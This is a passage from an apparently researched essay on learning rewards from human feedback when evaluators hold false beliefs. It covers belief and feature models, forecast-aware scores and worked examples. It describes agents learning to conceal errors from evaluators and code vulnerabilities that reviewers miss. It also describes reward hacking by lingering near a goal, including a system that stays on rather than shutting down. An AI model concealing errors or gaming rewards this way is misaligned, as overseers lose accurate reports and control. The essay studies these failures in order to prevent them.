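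Designers need a belief model only when reading every full record would take too long. They could then use a small sample of full records to estimate the evaluator's suspicion and rely on ordinary logs for the rest. The evaluator should probably rate the ordinary logs first, because seeing several hidden errors would make most people more suspicious of the next empty log. The estimate also has to hold for logs outside the sample. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, that people plan in the same way across tasks, and call it a strong one. Full records also don't help an evaluator who lacks the expertise to recognise the errors in them.

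### Asking evaluators what they think happened

The most direct remedy is to ask the evaluator, after they rate an empty log, how likely they think it is that the agent hid an error. If they answer 1/4, and the answer is accurate, the learner can divide −1.5 by 1/4 to get H.

The designer can offer the evaluator a bet instead of asking for a probability. The evaluator chooses between a prize that they win if the log hides an error and a one-in-three chance of the same prize. An evaluator who thinks the probability of a hidden error is 1/4 should take the one-in-three chance, but should bet on the log if the designer lowers that chance to one in five. The prize is the same either way, so the choice doesn't depend on how much they value it, and a few such questions narrow down the probability. This is a task with known values, like the tennis players' serves, though someone has to check the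 full record afterwards to settle the bet.

Asking evaluators about their beliefs can change those beliefs. An evaluator who had never thought of hidden errors will think of them when asked how likely one is, and will then report a belief they didn't have when they rated the log. An open question, such as what they think the agent did, avoids suggesting the possibility. Evans and colleagues' participants explained freely in writing, and few of their explanations fell outside the categories that the model could represent. However, they were explaining a stranger's walk, and evaluators may do worse at describing their own reasons.

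Some evidence gives reason to doubt self-reports in general. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which question order changed how people assessed their own values. They also cite experiments in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Neither finding is about the probability of a hidden event, so they don't show how accurate evaluators' reports would be.

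For rare events, evaluators would have to report their beliefs very accurately. If an evaluator thought there was a 2% chance of a hidden error but rounded it up to 5% in their report, the agent would learn to hide its errors.

Reports are more trustworthy if the designer can check them against other data. Suppose the evaluator reports a probability of 1/4, and fully observed comparisons give H a value of −6. If the evaluator averages over explanations, as the belief-aware learner assumes, they should prefer a reported skip to an empty log about 82% of the time. If they instead settle on one explanation each time they see an empty log, the figure should be about 62%. A few hundred comparisons would easily distinguish the two. If the observed figure matched neither, the designer would know, before training an agent on the result, that the report or the choice rule was wrong.

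## What if the evaluator is guessing about what happens after the clip ends?

Evaluators who see every frame of a short clip still miss any part of the outcome that comes after it ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a car travelling fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad happens before it ends, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

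### Three scores for a clip

A learner that uses the logistic choice rule has to assume which score the evaluator compares. The usual assumption is the *partial return*, which adds up the rewards within the clip:

Σ r(s, a), summed over the steps of the clip

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. This score leaves out what happens after the clip ends, so it is higher for the car that is about to crash.

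Knox and colleagues proposed *regret* instead, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Its negative is the *cumulative advantage*:

Σ (Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)), summed over the steps of the clip

V\*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from state s if it acts perfectly from then on, and Q\*(s, a) is the same total if it takes action a first. Each term is zero for a best action and negative for a mistake. The score ignores luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. It also assumes that evaluators can recognise the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues concede that this is less likely when evaluators have little expertise.

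The third score is the *bootstrapped return*, which Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, recommend:

Σ r(s, a) + V(final state)

V is the evaluator's own forecast of the reward still to come after the clip ends. Unlike V\*, it may be wrong.

### The treasure at the end of the row

Marklund and Van Roy compare the scores in a grid where the evaluator wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. We can add numbers to their example with a row of seven cells, where the robot starts in the second cell and the treasure is in the last. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the treasure gives a reward of 10. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to the first cell. In clip B, it takes two steps right.

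An evaluator who knows the grid prefers B. Another evaluator believes the row wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. They prefer A because they think the treasure is now only one step away.

| Score | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage, evaluator knows the grid | −2 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage, evaluator believes it wraps | 0 | −3 |
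| Bootstrapped return, evaluator knows the grid | 3 | 5 |
| Bootstrapped return, evaluator believes it wraps | 8 | 5 |

Suppose the learner correctly models the row as not wrapping, and the mistaken evaluator prefers A by 3 points. A partial-return learner has no term for the future, so it has to attribute the whole preference to what happens in the clips. If it gives each cell a reward, it may give the left end a high one. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage infers that the evaluator considers moving left the best decision, which makes sense in the real row only if there is something valuable on the left. With either learner, the agent can end up at the wrong end of the row.

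A learner that assumes the bootstrapped return can also explain the feedback by inferring that the evaluator forecasts 9 points from the left end. It can keep the treasure as the goal, discard the forecast, and plan a route with its own map.

### Separating the forecast from the goal

A single comparison can't show whether the evaluator likes the left end for itself or for what they think comes next. A third clip can, because rewards count at every step, while the forecast counts only once, at the end of the clip. Suppose this clip shows the robot stepping left and then waiting there for two more steps. If the left end were rewarding in itself, waiting there would raise the score. But the evaluator gives this clip a score of −3 + 9 = 6, which is 2 points less than clip A, because each extra step has a reward of −1.

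More generally, if two clips end in the same state, their forecasts cancel and the choice depends only on the rewards. Once the learner has the rewards, it can infer the forecasts from clips with different endings. In practice it fits both at once, using the same cross-entropy loss as before and one extra number for each state. It doesn't need to model why the evaluator expects so much from the left end. It avoids the general problem of inferring beliefs and values together by assuming that false beliefs affect only the forecast and that the evaluator judges everything within the clip correctly.

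Marklund and Van Roy prove an *alignment theorem* from two axioms:

- The evaluator's preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones, follow some reward function. They prefer the future with the higher expected total reward.
- The evaluator has some picture of how the agent will act and how the world will respond. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the complete future that this picture predicts from it. The picture can be false.

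The theorem shows that some combination of a reward function and a forecast reproduces all of the evaluator's preferences between clips, and that in *any* such combination, the reward function ranks complete futures as the evaluator would.

To prove the second part, suppose two reward functions both fit the same evaluator, and compare only clips with the same final state. The two functions must agree on the best and worst single steps, so we can rescale both to give these steps 1 and 0. Suppose the first function gives some other step 0.6 and the second gives it 0.4. Compare a long clip that repeats this step with an equally long one that mixes the best and worst steps at random, half and half. The repeated step ranks above the mixture under the first function but below it under the second, so the two functions can't both fit the same evaluator. They can therefore differ only in scale and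 by a constant, neither of which changes the ranking.

Under the ordinary choice rule, the learner infers how much better one step is than another from the evaluator's mistakes. With long clips, it can infer this even if the evaluator never makes a mistake, because it can vary the mixture of steps in them. With short clips, it still needs something like the logistic rule.

The second axiom is more restrictive than it looks, because it requires the evaluator to believe that a clip has only a temporary effect on the long-run future. Someone who thinks a deleted database is gone for good may not believe this, and software agents can do many things that are hard to undo. The theorem also covers preferences between all sequences of states and actions, including impossible ones, but a designer can normally show evaluators only what an agent actually did.

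### Two evaluators with the same goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid. Two simulated evaluators both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. Each step in that corner earned a reward of 1, and steps in other cells earned nothing. Both evaluators believed the robot got closer to the goal with 90% probability at each step. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls, while the other thought the grid wrapped around and therefore expected the robot to do well from any corner.

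The clips were random walks of length 3, and the evaluators chose between them using the logistic rule with the bootstrapped return as the score. To make learning harder, the researchers removed clips that ended in the same state. The learner recovered the same reward function from both evaluators. After about 15,000 comparisons, its typical error was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is a lot of feedback for 25 cells. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate one person would take between 12 and 21 hours to provide it. A practical system would use a neural network that generalises between similar states, but the experiment doesn't show how much feedback that would save.

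Learning also became much slower when the researchers multiplied the first evaluator's forecasts by 2, 4 or 8. When forecasts are large, the rewards have little effect on which clip the evaluator picks. If one clip's ending looks 8 points better than the other's, the evaluator picks that clip more than 99.9% of the time, whether or not it contains an extra reward of 1. If both clips end in the same state, the same reward raises the probability from 50% to 73%. Learning was indeed faster when all clips ended in the same state, and the advantage grew with the size of the forecasts.

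### Making the forecast matter less

A designer who can make both clips end in the same state therefore doesn't need to model the forecast. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses full trajectories that begin and end in the same state, partly to avoid assuming that people judge clips by partial return. But a judgement of a long trajectory reveals little about which steps were good or bad.

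Longer clips also leave less to guess. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, train a policy directly on comparisons of clips, assuming that evaluators add a rough forecast to the rewards they see. The error in the estimated value of a policy is at most

1/(1 − γ) · √(L · ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

with probability 1 − δ. L is the length of each clip, N the total number of steps that evaluators watch, γ the discount factor and ν the largest error in a forecast. Longer clips shrink the second term, because they push the forecast further into the discounted future. With γ at 0.99, a clip needs about 70 steps to halve it. But they increase the first term, because the same viewing time covers fewer clips.

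In tests with a simulated running robot, the best clip length rose with the viewing budget, as the formula predicts. But the simulated evaluator's forecast was the reward the robot went on to earn in the same run. The tests therefore provide little evidence about evaluators with false beliefs, whose forecasting errors would remain however many clips they watched.

Another option is to show evaluators what happens next. *RLHS* simulates the consequences of a chatbot's advice, such as whether a product meets the customer's needs, before asking for feedback. In a shopping task, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcomes raised both. Language models gave the feedback during training, but the method also did better in a study with human participants.

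Designers could also ask people to ignore the future. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge clips by either partial return or regret, and people's choices came to closely match the score they were taught. When people had to apply their training to a new task in a follow-up experiment, their choices failed to match one of the scores, possibly because the training had tired them out.

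### Which score do people use?

Marklund and Van Roy analyze what happens when the learner assumes the wrong score. The table shows whether unlimited choices reliably lead to a reward function that matches the evaluator's goals. In the middle row, the learner knows how the environment really works.

| What the evaluator compares | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
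|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the evaluator's beliefs are correct | Only if the evaluator's beliefs are correct | Only if the evaluator's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

A learner that assumes evaluators judge clips by bootstrapped return never does worse than one that assumes an alternative, because it can set the forecast V to zero if evaluators don't make one. A partial-return learner can't adjust for forecasts when evaluators do make them. Suppose one action is worth 0 and another 0.5, but evaluators forecast a return of 1 from the state where clips of the first action end and −1 from the state where clips of the second end. They prefer the first clip by 1.5 points and pick it 82% of the time. If such pairs are common enough in the data, the partial-return learner ranks the worse action higher, even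 if the forecasts are accurate.

The middle row is a serious exception. An evaluator who judges decisions and believes the row wraps around approves when the robot pushes left against the wall, even though the clip shows the robot staying in place. The false belief affects how they judge the step itself, so putting that belief into a forecast no longer works.

We therefore need to know whether people judge decisions or outcomes, and the evidence doesn't settle this. Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a grid-world task and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. But each action in that task had only one possible result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that in such tasks, regret depends only on the rewards in the clip and the values of its first and last states. This makes regret very similar to the bootstrapped return, a measure they left to future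 work. The finding suggests that people consider the future, but it doesn't show whether their forecasts are accurate.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that expectations affect choices. Participants compared videos of fast and cautious driving by a simulated self-driving car. Beforehand, some watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw neither. Those who had seen it crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen it drive well. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that had seen no video beforehand. Each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers given with very high confidence.

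Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators representative examples of what the agent can do, to make their expectations more accurate. Marklund and Van Roy's learner would instead try to remove the effect of those expectations without changing them. The two approaches could be combined, though the learner would need more than one V for an evaluator whose expectations change during data collection.

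### Treating means as ends

Even an evaluator's perfect forecasts can mislead a learner that mistakes them for rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much harm this mistake can do in an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, worth 0. To reach the goal, it must pass through a middle state, worth −1, and after the goal it returns to the waiting state.

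Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the agent needs 50 steps on average to leave the waiting state. A full cycle then takes 52 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.37 per step. Suppose also that the learner gives the middle state a reward of 1, because evaluators are pleased to see the agent getting close to the goal. Under the learned rewards, the cycle earns 21/52, or about 0.4 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and actually earns −1 per step, the worst average possible.

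Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of the forecast into the reward, however small, has this result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They also prove that standard reward learning can learn the forecast itself as the reward. If evaluators choose between single steps from the same state by bootstrapped return, a partial-return learner that gives each state a reward learns V, up to a constant.

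Something similar happened in an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function favoured the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learns to value the first steps of a treatment for compulsive behaviour. A cured patient would leave, so the therapist might keep asking for one-minute breaks from hand-washing and never move on to longer ones. If people want a system to shut down and approve of each step towards shutdown, the system could get more reward by staying on and repeating the steps.

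Mistaking the optimal advantage for a reward should be safer, because it is never above zero, so the agent can't increase its total reward by lingering. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. According to Marklund and colleagues' summary of its results, using exact optimal advantages as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but agents trained on approximate ones performed poorly.

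### Anticipation in language models

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most feedback on language models concerns a complete response to a single prompt, so the choice of score makes little difference. The choice matters more for unfinished reasoning or long conversations, where evaluators may judge a step by where they expect it to lead.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to such steps. Its method, RePO, compares the best achievable value with the value expected if the model that wrote the response continues in its usual way. In a test on a four-billion-parameter model, RePO had a length-adjusted win rate of 55% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The rate was 33% for direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model, and 52% for KTO,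 which is based on research into how people weigh gains and losses. KTO did better than RePO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

The training preferences came from a synthetic dataset and, for mathematics, from checking whether the final answer was correct. The results therefore show that regret can be a useful training objective, but not that people judge reasoning by regret. RePO also has no separate term for an evaluator's mistaken forecast.

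*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) deliberately combines reward and forecast in one network. An ordinary reward model gives a meaningful score only at the end of a response. Nikulkov trains the score at every earlier point to predict the final one. Using scores from the halfway point, the largest model identified the better of two responses 89% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary reward model. These scores predict the network's own final score, not what an evaluator expected.

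Combining the two is fairly safe if training uses only the final score as the reward and treats the earlier ones as forecasts, as Nikulkov's reinforcement learning experiments do. If a system received the full score again at every word, it could increase its total reward by prolonging a promising response, much like the agent on the ladder.

### When the forecast depends on more than the final state

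The bootstrapped return bases the forecast on the state where the clip ends, but people may also learn about the agent from the clip. If a car swerves and recovers, an evaluator might expect it to drive worse later than a steadier car that ends up in the same place. The forecasts for the two clips then no longer cancel, and the learner attributes the lower score to the swerve itself. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling evaluators who update their beliefs as they watch, but leave this to future work.

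The clips also have to show some of the outcomes that evaluators care about. If no clip reached the treasure, the learner could infer that evaluators expect something good on the right, but not what it is.

Events hidden within the clip remain a problem too. In the constructed log example, a learner that fitted rewards and forecasts to the real trajectory would still credit the hidden error with the evaluator's judgement of an empty log. Marklund and Van Roy propose combining their model with Lang and colleagues' work. One way to do this would be to average over everything the evaluator thinks may have happened:

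score of o = Σ B(τ | o) · (G(τ) + V(final state of τ)), summed over all clips τ that the evaluator considers possible

Here G(τ) is the return within the clip. The learner could still infer V from choices, but the designer would again have to supply B, the evaluator's beliefs about what happened during the clip.

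## Can beliefs about a few features replace beliefs about whole trajectories?

People who read a log form a few impressions, such as that the program seems to work, the agent was probably careful, or something may have gone wrong near the end. They don't assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced the log. In the earlier task with 10²⁰ possible trajectories, a person who considered a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years to complete one row of the belief matrix.

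Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, which are properties that matter to the evaluator. The evaluator places a value on each feature and judges a log by how strongly they think each one is present.

### Two lists of strengths

A feature model gives every trajectory a list of numbers that state how strongly each feature is really present. Lang and Forré call the function that produces these lists the *ontology*. A second function, the *feature belief function*, gives every observation a similar list, which states how strongly the evaluator perceives each feature. Write λᵢ(τ) for the true strength of feature i in trajectory τ, εᵢ(o) for its perceived strength in observation o, and wᵢ for the value the evaluator places on it. Then

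return of τ = Σ λᵢ(τ) · wᵢ

judged value of o = Σ εᵢ(o) · wᵢ

with both sums running over the features. The same values appear in both formulas, so a learner can infer them from the evaluator's judgements and then apply them to what really happened.

The constructed log example needs only two features. An error is worth −4 and concealing it is worth another −2, so a hidden error is worth −6.

| | Error | Concealment | Value |
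|---|---|---|---|
| Skip, reported or silent (true strengths) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible error (true strengths) | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Hidden error (true strengths) | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| "Skipped" log (perceived strengths) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Error" log (perceived strengths) | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Empty log (perceived strengths) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.5 |

The learner infers from the "Error" log that an error is worth −4. The empty log then gives 0.25 · (−4) + 0.25 · w = −1.5, so w, the value of concealment, is −2. The learner therefore gets the right value for a hidden error without needing a probability for any trajectory. It also no longer has to assume separately that silent and reported skips are equally good, because they have the same features.

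The model also covers an evaluator who assigns a probability to every trajectory. Their perceived strength for a feature is its average true strength across trajectories, weighted by those probabilities. The two values of 0.25 are averages of this kind.

The feature model also allows beliefs that no set of probabilities could produce. An evaluator might believe to degree 0.1 that an error occurred and to degree 0.3 that an error was concealed, even though an error must occur before it can be concealed. People's beliefs are probably often inconsistent in this way, and the learner can still use them if it has accurate values for them.

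### Seeing everything and misunderstanding it

Someone reviewing a short program can read every line and still miss a security vulnerability. A belief matrix handles this case poorly because the reviewer has no doubt about which program they are looking at. A belief-aware learner would therefore treat approval of the program as approval of the vulnerability, just as a naive learner would.

In the feature model, the reviewer observes the whole trajectory, but the two lists of strengths differ. The vulnerability has a true strength of 1 and a perceived strength of 0. Adding a camera or a longer log would not help this reviewer. The model does not distinguish between a fact the reviewer could not see and one they saw but did not understand, because the learner needs only the size of the resulting mistake.

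### When the judgements are enough

Lang and Forré's belief model has four parts: the features, the ontology, the feature belief function, and the set of feature values that the learner considers. That set can include every possible list of values, or the designer can narrow it with an assumption about what evaluators want.

Suppose a learner changes its estimate of the feature values in a way that leaves the judged value of every observation the same. The evaluator's feedback can't count against such a change. If the change also leaves every return the same, it is harmless. The *ambiguity* of the model consists of the changes in returns that can arise in this way, and a model is *complete* if there are none. With Λ for the table of true strengths, E for the table of perceived strengths and V for the allowed values, the ambiguity is

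Λ(ker E ∩ V)

This has the same form as the result for whole trajectories, with a table of features in place of the belief matrix.

Lang and Forré show that completeness holds if the lists of perceived strengths *span* the list of true strengths of every trajectory. This means that each trajectory's true list can be built by multiplying some of the perceived lists by constants and adding the results. The trajectory's return is then the same combination of the judged values. For example, the true list for a hidden error, (1, 1), is four times the perceived list for the empty log, (0.25, 0.25), so the hidden error's return is four times the empty log's judged value, or 4 · (−1.5) = −6.

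The learner can therefore value a trajectory correctly even if the evaluator misperceives it. The evaluator only has to perceive its features somewhere among the trajectories they judge, in combinations varied enough for the learner to estimate each feature's value separately.

Completeness also doesn't require the learner to identify each feature's value. If two features always occur together and evaluators always perceive them equally strongly, the learner can infer only their combined value from the judgements, but that is all it needs to calculate what they contribute to any return.

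### Four stories

In one example, Lang and Forré infer a child's values from the child's judgements of four stories. They get values of −2, 2, 1 and −1 for the four features. The features and strengths below are invented to produce the same values.

| Story | Frightening | Animals | Jokes | A moral | Child's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
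| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Stories A, B and C each contain two of the first three features, so their ratings total twice the combined value of those features. That total is 2, so the combined value is 1. Subtracting each story's rating from 1 gives the value of the feature it lacks: 1 for jokes, −2 for frightening scenes and 2 for animals. It then follows from Story D's rating that the value of a moral is −1.

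Now suppose the child dozes through the frightening scene in another story, which also has animals and a moral. The child rates the story at 2 − 1 = 1. The learner can predict that rating and still value the story at 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, the rating the child would have given if awake.

This calculation uses ratings with a fixed zero, but comparisons give only the differences between ratings. Every story in the table has exactly two features, so adding half a point to the value of each feature would raise all four ratings by one point, and the child would make the same choices. But it would raise the story with three features by one and a half points. Adding a constant to all the judgements can therefore change how the returns compare with each other when the model uses features, whereas with a belief matrix it corresponds to adding the same constant to all the returns.

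Adding a fifth story would solve the problem if it contained either only jokes or none of the features. A story with none of the features would serve as the zero point, as the reported skip does in the log example.

### The vulnerability nobody notices

Lang and Forré's code example shows what happens when an evaluator does not perceive a feature. In a version with invented numbers, the evaluator reviews three programs. A working program is worth 4, clear comments are worth 1 and a vulnerability is worth −10.

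| Program | True strengths (works, comments, vulnerability) | Perceived strengths | Rating | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | −6 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The last number in every perceived list is zero, so any value for a vulnerability fits the ratings equally well.

A naive learner that uses the same features would estimate with confidence, but wrongly, that vulnerabilities are worth 0, because program 1 works, contains a vulnerability and has a rating of 4. A belief-aware learner has no evidence for that estimate but may still produce it. If it starts with every feature value at 0 and adjusts the values by gradient descent, its estimate for vulnerabilities stays at 0, and it ends up with the same estimates as the naive learner. The advantage of the belief model is that a designer can find the column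 of zeros before training an agent.

Adding a program with an obvious vulnerability solves this. Program 4 works, has no comments and stores passwords where anyone can read them. The evaluator notices the vulnerability, so the perceived strengths are (1, 0, 1), and they rate the program at −6. Since a working program is worth 4, a vulnerability must be worth −10. The learner can now value program 1 at −6 too, although the evaluator still misses the vulnerability there and would rate it at 4.

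The naive learner doesn't benefit in the same way. It cannot distinguish programs 1 and 4, which have ratings of 4 and −6. A least-squares fit therefore averages the ratings to −1 and gives a vulnerability a value of −5. If the evaluator noticed only one vulnerability in ten, the average would be 3 and the inferred value −1. An agent trained on that value would accept a vulnerability in exchange for anything worth more than one point.

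With features, one conspicuous example can correct the value of every inconspicuous one. This is their main advantage over whole trajectories, where a judgement about one program may give the learner no information about another.

### Covering an evaluator whose concepts are unknown

The examples assume that the designer knows which features the evaluator has in mind and how strongly the evaluator perceives each one. Lang and Forré weaken this assumption with *covering*. A stand-in model covers the true one if, for any feature values the true model allows, some feature values in the stand-in give every trajectory the same return and every observation the same judged value. The stand-in may use completely different features.

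Suppose the evaluator in the log example thinks only about how much of a mess the agent has made, without distinguishing between errors and concealment. A visible error is a mess of strength 2, a hidden error is a mess of strength 3, and an empty log gives the impression of a mess of strength 0.75. Each unit of mess is worth −2, so the returns and judgements are the same as before.

The designer's model with errors and concealment can represent this evaluator by valuing an error at two units of mess and concealment at one. This gives 2 units for a visible error, 3 for a hidden one and 0.25 · 2 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.75 for the empty log. But a model with only mess can't represent an evaluator who minds errors and doesn't care about concealment.

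Lang and Forré prove that a learner can safely use a stand-in model if it is complete and covers the true one. Any allowed feature values that reproduce the evaluator's judgements in the stand-in will then also give the correct returns.

Because the stand-in covers the true model, it has at least one list of values that reproduces both the judgements and the returns. The learner may find a different list that reproduces the judgements, but in a complete model, lists that agree on every judgement also agree on every return. The learner's list therefore gives the correct returns, even if its features mean nothing to the evaluator.

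A designer can check completeness by calculation, because it depends only on the stand-in. Covering is harder to check, since the true model is unknown. If no feature values in the stand-in reproduce the judgements, it doesn't cover the evaluator, but a good fit is only weak evidence that it does. Suppose the evaluator's suspicion of a hidden error is 0.3, so they judge the empty log at −1.8, while the designer's model still has strengths of 0.25. The model fits this judgement perfectly if the value of concealment is set to −3.2, but that puts a hidden error at −7.2 instead of −6. A stand-in can cover the evaluator even if the designer is wrong about the evaluator's concepts, but the designer still has to estimate the evaluator's suspicion correctly.

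The designer could make the model more flexible by adding a feature for "unease", which evaluators perceive only in empty logs and which no trajectory actually has. The model could then match any judgement of the empty log, so it would cover evaluators with any level of suspicion. But the learner could no longer tell whether evaluators marked the log down for possible concealment or out of unease, so concealment could have any value and the model would be incomplete.

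In general, a useful model has to be flexible enough to include the real evaluator but restrictive enough for their feedback to provide some information about the returns. A model with a separate feature for every trajectory and another for every observation covers all evaluators, but their judgements then provide no information about the returns. The naive learner has the opposite problem when evaluators see whole trajectories. Its model is complete, but it covers only evaluators who judge everything at its true value.

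Covering also can't make up for missing information. If the true model is incomplete, it allows two sets of returns that lead to identical judgements. A complete model can't represent both, so no complete model covers the true one. No choice of features would reveal how much evaluators mind a vulnerability they never notice.

### A hand and a button

An assumption about the evaluator's values can fill in what the feedback leaves undetermined. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a 2×2 grid. Each can be in any of the four cells, which makes 16 arrangements. Suppose that each arrangement is its own feature, and that the evaluator can tell what is happening only when the button is in the top left cell. Their judgements then determine the values of four arrangements and give no information about the values of the other twelve.

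If the evaluator's values are symmetric, so that rotating or reflecting the whole grid doesn't change them, only three values remain.

| Where the hand is | Arrangements | Arrangements the evaluator can make out |
|---|---|---|
| On the button | 4 | 1 |
| In a cell next to the button | 8 | 2 |
| Diagonally across from the button | 4 | 1 |

The evaluator can make out at least one arrangement of each kind. If they value a hand on the button at 3, a hand next to it at 1 and a hand diagonally across from it at 0, the learner knows the value of all 16 arrangements and no ambiguity remains. The evaluator's perceptions still span only four of the 16 features, so the spanning condition is sufficient for completeness but not necessary. The symmetry assumption makes V smaller in the formula for the ambiguity, because changing the value of an arrangement that the evaluator can't make out would also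 change the value of one that they can.

The symmetry assumption is partly testable, because it fails if the evaluator gives different values to the two visible arrangements with the hand next to the button. But this test doesn't cover the rest of the grid. If the bottom right cell were next to a hot stove, the evaluator might not want the hand there at all, and the learner would have no evidence of this.

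Assuming symmetry makes it easier for a model to be complete but harder for it to cover the evaluator, because it excludes every evaluator who cares which corner the button is in. In a real task, a designer might assume that evaluators don't care what a file is called or which of two equivalent commands an agent used. Such assumptions are often reasonable and can remove a lot of ambiguity. In the CUDA task, for example, treating the two successful installations as equally good would correctly determine the value of each. But the designer risks repeating the naive learner's mistake of giving outcomes the same score because they look alike.

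### Values that don't add up

The feature model assumes that a trajectory's value is a weighted sum of its features, so a vulnerability lowers the value by the same amount wherever it occurs. But a vulnerability in a program that doesn't run may be harmless. Suppose evaluators mind vulnerabilities only in working programs, and the only vulnerability they notice is in a broken one. They rate that program at 0, and the learner infers that vulnerabilities are worth 0. It then values program 1 at 4 instead of −6, even though the spanning condition holds.

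A designer can add a feature for "works and has a vulnerability", which makes the sum correct again. But the number of added features can grow quickly, because 20 features form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of any size. The evaluator's beliefs about individual features also don't determine their beliefs about combinations. Someone who thinks a program has a 50% chance of working and a 50% chance of having a vulnerability could assign any probability from 0 to 50% to both being true.

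The vulnerabilities people notice may also be atypical. An evaluator might mark program 4 down heavily because storing readable passwords is careless or makes the program easy to exploit. If that accounted for 4 of the 10 points, the learner would overstate the harm of a subtle vulnerability. In other cases, subtle flaws may be worse. A designer could add a separate feature for how blatant a flaw is, but evaluators would then have to notice some subtle flaws for the learner to estimate their harm.

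### Finding features, and making people notice them

Leaving out a feature can distort the values of the others. If program 4 were also badly formatted and the evaluator took off 2 points for it, a model with no formatting feature would assign a vulnerability a value of −12. A model with too many features is safer in this respect, as long as the feedback is varied enough to keep it complete.

The requirement that evaluators notice every bad feature at least sometimes is hardest to meet where oversight matters most. A vulnerability is a known kind of flaw, so a designer can plant one and point it out. But a more capable system might do harm of a kind that no evaluator has ever recognised, and designers would have no example to plant. Training could also make such a feature more common, since the learned values would not penalise it.

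For known flaws, the designer needs at least one clear example per feature, whereas the full record would have to be shown to people for every trajectory they misjudge. The learner also has to model correctly when the evaluator noticed a flaw. If it wrongly modeled the evaluator as having missed the vulnerability in program 4, it would have to attribute the low rating to something else.

A designer might get perceived strengths from a general account of how people go wrong, instead of setting them for each log. *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models agents whose mental limits lead to biased beliefs. In simulated navigation with fading memory, its method accurately inferred the agents' limits from fewer than 100 steps of behaviour. Evaluators reading long logs may forget in a similar way. Suppose the impression of an error starts at full strength and fades by a constant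 proportion with every line read afterwards. An evaluator takes off 2 points for an error 50 lines before the end of a log, and 1 point for the same error 100 lines before the end. The impression therefore halves every 50 lines, and the error at full strength is worth −4.

This recovers both the belief and the value, but their accuracy depends on the assumed form of forgetting. If evaluators skim, so that even a fresh error registers at only half strength, the error's real value is −8.

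As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested the feature model with real evaluators or published a detailed reply to it. Lang's doctoral thesis, *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning* (2026), bases a chapter on the same proposal, and its summary describes theoretical conditions and outlines how to apply them in practice. The requirements above therefore come from the mathematics, and it is unknown how often real feedback meets them.

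### Who measures the true strengths?

Even when the evaluator's perceptions are known, the learner needs the ontology, including the fact that program 1 contains a vulnerability, which the evaluator missed. Someone with a reliable vulnerability detector wouldn't need a belief model. They could show the evaluator the detector's results, or ask how much a vulnerability matters and subtract that amount whenever it finds one.

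The feature model is therefore most useful when a computer can detect a property that people can't easily name or display. For example, a neural network trained on a lot of code might respond differently to safe and unsafe programs without providing a labelled list of flaws. Covering suits this situation because the stand-in's features don't have to correspond to anything the evaluator would recognise. So Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal representations of AI models adapted to mimic the evaluator, though they call the proposal preliminary.

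## Could a language model stand in for the evaluator's beliefs?

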